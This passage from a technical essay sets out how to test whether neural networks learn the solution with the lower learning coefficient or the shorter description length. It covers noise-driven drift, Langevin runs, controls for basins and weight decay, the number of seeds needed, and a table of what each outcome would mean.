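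The same paper suggests why trained networks may still depend on their starting weights. In a random walk, the distance traveled grows as the square root of time. For one small language model it grew as time to the power 0.33, and for the image classifier ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004. At ResNet18's rate, doubling the distance would take 2²⁵⁰ times as long, so that network has effectively stopped moving.

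A network can also get stuck because training uses too little noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result depends on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity. If the noise goes to zero first, the network can remain in the earliest solution it reached. If training time goes to infinity first, the network ends where the posterior concentrates. Ordinary training is closer to the first case.

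### How noise can favor a lower λ

Noise can move a network toward a lower λ even when the loss stays the same. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyzes how noisy gradient descent moves among weights that all have zero loss. Its calculation covers, for example, a network with two weights and the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. Close to the x₁-axis, the loss grows as x₂², so λ = 1/2. Close to the x₂-axis, it grows as x₁⁴, so λ = 1/4. A network that starts on the x₁-axis drifts toward the x₂-axis, with a pull inversely proportional to the remaining distance, and stays on the x₂-axis once it arrives.

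This mechanism works only if a continuous path of zero-loss weights connects the two solutions. If the solutions lie in separate regions, as the test of equal-loss solutions assumes, the drift can lower λ within each region but can't move a network from one to the other. Larsson also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that the loss is smooth (analytic), which excludes ReLU networks. He derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it.

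In Larsson's model the dataset is fixed, and the inverse of the learning rate replaces n in the free energy formula. If ordinary training behaved this way and ran long enough, the odds of the lower-λ solution would grow as (1/learning rate)^Δλ. With Δλ = 0.5, a tenfold cut in the learning rate would multiply those odds by about 3.2, and more data would barely change them.

Training without noise also leads to flat odds. As n grows, the average loss approaches a fixed function, so the share of seeds that reach each solution approaches a constant, whatever the values of λ and description length. Flat odds are therefore evidence for description length only if their level also changes with ΔK as predicted. Varying the learning rate as well as n would test whether λ acts through the noise.

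### Comparing ordinary training with the posterior

A second set of runs with Langevin dynamics can show which goal has the higher posterior probability in the same network. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives that, with noise at temperature T and weight decay γ, the long-run distribution of the weights is a posterior whose prior has variance T/γ.

Most training code minimizes the average loss, so T has to shrink as 1/n to match the free energy formula. The weight decay must also shrink as 1/n, which is an exception to the earlier advice to keep it fixed. If the weight decay stays fixed, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples makes the prior variance ten times smaller. In the toy model of superposition, reducing that variance from 1 to 0.1 would raise the prior's penalty on the hexagon relative to the pentagon from 2.75 to 27.5, and move the predicted switch from 601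 examples to roughly 1,900.

Langevin runs can also get stuck, so the experimenter should start half of them from each solution. If the shares from the two groups converge, the starting points probably no longer affect them. If the shares don't converge, the runs have not yet sampled the posterior.

### Other explanations and how to control for them

Either measure can seem to predict the learned goal when ease of reaching a solution is the real cause, because the solution that is simpler by that measure may also have the larger basin of attraction. The control is again to start ordinary training from each solution as well as from random weights. If networks stay at whichever solution they start from, the share of random starts that reach each solution reflects the basins, and neither complexity measure explains the result.

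Agents need another control because they generate their own training data. A mouse that heads for the corner early on will collect mostly corner episodes. The experimenter can avoid this by training all seeds on one fixed pool of episodes and reweighting the episodes as Elliott and colleagues do. The pool should include both corner-seeking and cheese-seeking behavior. If a random policy generated the pool, it would choose each move with probability 0.25. A mouse that chooses the same moves with probability 0.9 each would give a matching ten-move episode a weight of about 366,000, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate.

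Differences in learning speed can create a trend with n, since a larger dataset often means more training steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* separates how much the posterior favors each solution, which the LLC ranks, from when the optimizer moves a network between solutions. The experimenter should use the same number of steps at every n, then repeat the runs with an input change that affects learning speed but neither complexity measure, such as extra copies of the cheese channel.

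Weight decay shifts the log odds by a constant amount towards the solution with the smaller weight norm, so its effect can look like a difference in description length. The experimenter should measure the norms of both solutions and repeat the comparison at several strengths of weight decay, including zero. In Larsson's analysis, weight decay adds a pull towards zero along the set of solutions but does not change their learning coefficients.

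The initial weights alone can decide the outcome, as they did in the sorting experiment. To control for this, the experimenter can repeat the experiment with the initial weights at several scales. For very small networks, the experimenter can also measure how often random weights compute each rule, as Mingard and colleagues did. A rule with a prior probability far below one in a hundred million can't be detected with a hundred million samples, so this sampling is impractical for most goals.

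### How many seeds are needed

Suppose the share of seeds that reach each solution matches its posterior probability, and the true odds are 32 to 1. Each run then has a 1 in 33 chance of ending in the rarer solution. The chance that none of N runs ends there is (32/33)^N, which is about 5% for 100 runs and 1% for 150. If the odds are 316 to 1, the chance that none of 150 runs ends there is about 62%.

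| True odds | Chance of missing the rarer solution in 100 runs | In 150 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 in the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | practically zero | practically zero | 16 |
| 10 to 1 | less than 0.01% | practically zero | 48 |
| 32 to 1 | 5% | 1% | 136 |
| 316 to 1 | 73% | 62% | about 1,270 |

With 150 runs, an experimenter can still tell odds of 32 to 1 from odds of 316 to 1 fairly well. The rarer solution appears at most once in 92% of such experiments if the odds are 316 to 1, but in only 6% if they are 32 to 1. But if it never appears, the data rule out only odds below about 50 to 1, at 95% confidence. They can't distinguish 100 to 1 from a million to 1, so they can't reveal a slope.

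The last column of the table comes from the formula 1/√(N·p·(1 − p)) for the standard error of the log odds, where N is the number of runs and p is the share that end in one solution. Each run is most informative when the odds are even, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. At very uneven odds, almost every run ends in the common solution, so it takes many runs to estimate how rare the other one is.

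The slope test needs many more seeds when one solution is much more common than the other. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, Δλ = 0.5 multiplies the odds by ten. If the odds rise from about 1:3 to 3:1, roughly 20 seeds at each sample size make the change in log odds three times its standard error. If they rise from 32:1 to 316:1, that takes about 600 seeds at each size, and even then only about two runs at the larger size would end in the rarer solution.

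The experimenter can move a pair closer to even odds by changing the initial weight scale or the number of copies of an input channel, since neither changes Δλ. But these changes shift the line's intercept, so the experimenter can't use the intercept from those runs to test description length. Each seed should also get its own sample of training data, because a chance feature of a shared dataset would affect every run and make the standard errors above too small.

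### What each outcome would mean

The outcomes below assume a pair with equal loss, where A has the shorter description and B has the lower λ. They also assume that the experimenter has applied the controls and measured several other pairs with the same Δλ and different ΔK. An account "holds" if it predicts what trained networks learn and "fails" if it doesn't.

| Outcome | Learning coefficient | Description length |
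|---|---|---|
| B's odds grow as n^Δλ and don't depend on ΔK | holds | fails |
| B's odds grow as n^Δλ and halve with each extra bit of ΔK | holds for the slope | holds for the intercept |
| B's odds are flat in n and halve with each extra bit of ΔK | fails, unless the odds depend on the learning rate as λ predicts | holds |
| B's odds are flat in n and ΔK, but grow as (1/learning rate)^Δλ | holds, with the learning rate in place of n | fails |
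| B's odds are flat in n, ΔK and the learning rate | fails | fails |
| B's odds grow with n, but the slope doesn't follow Δλ when the network's width changes | fails; look for a loss gap or a difference in learning speed | fails |
| A's odds grow with n | fails; first check for a loss gap | fails |
| Langevin runs follow λ, but ordinary training doesn't | holds for the posterior only | holds only if the odds in ordinary training follow ΔK |
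| Networks stay in whichever solution they start from | no test of the posterior; the basins decide | no test of the posterior; the basins decide |
| Most networks learn a third solution | fails, unless that solution has a still lower λ | fails, unless that solution has a still shorter description |
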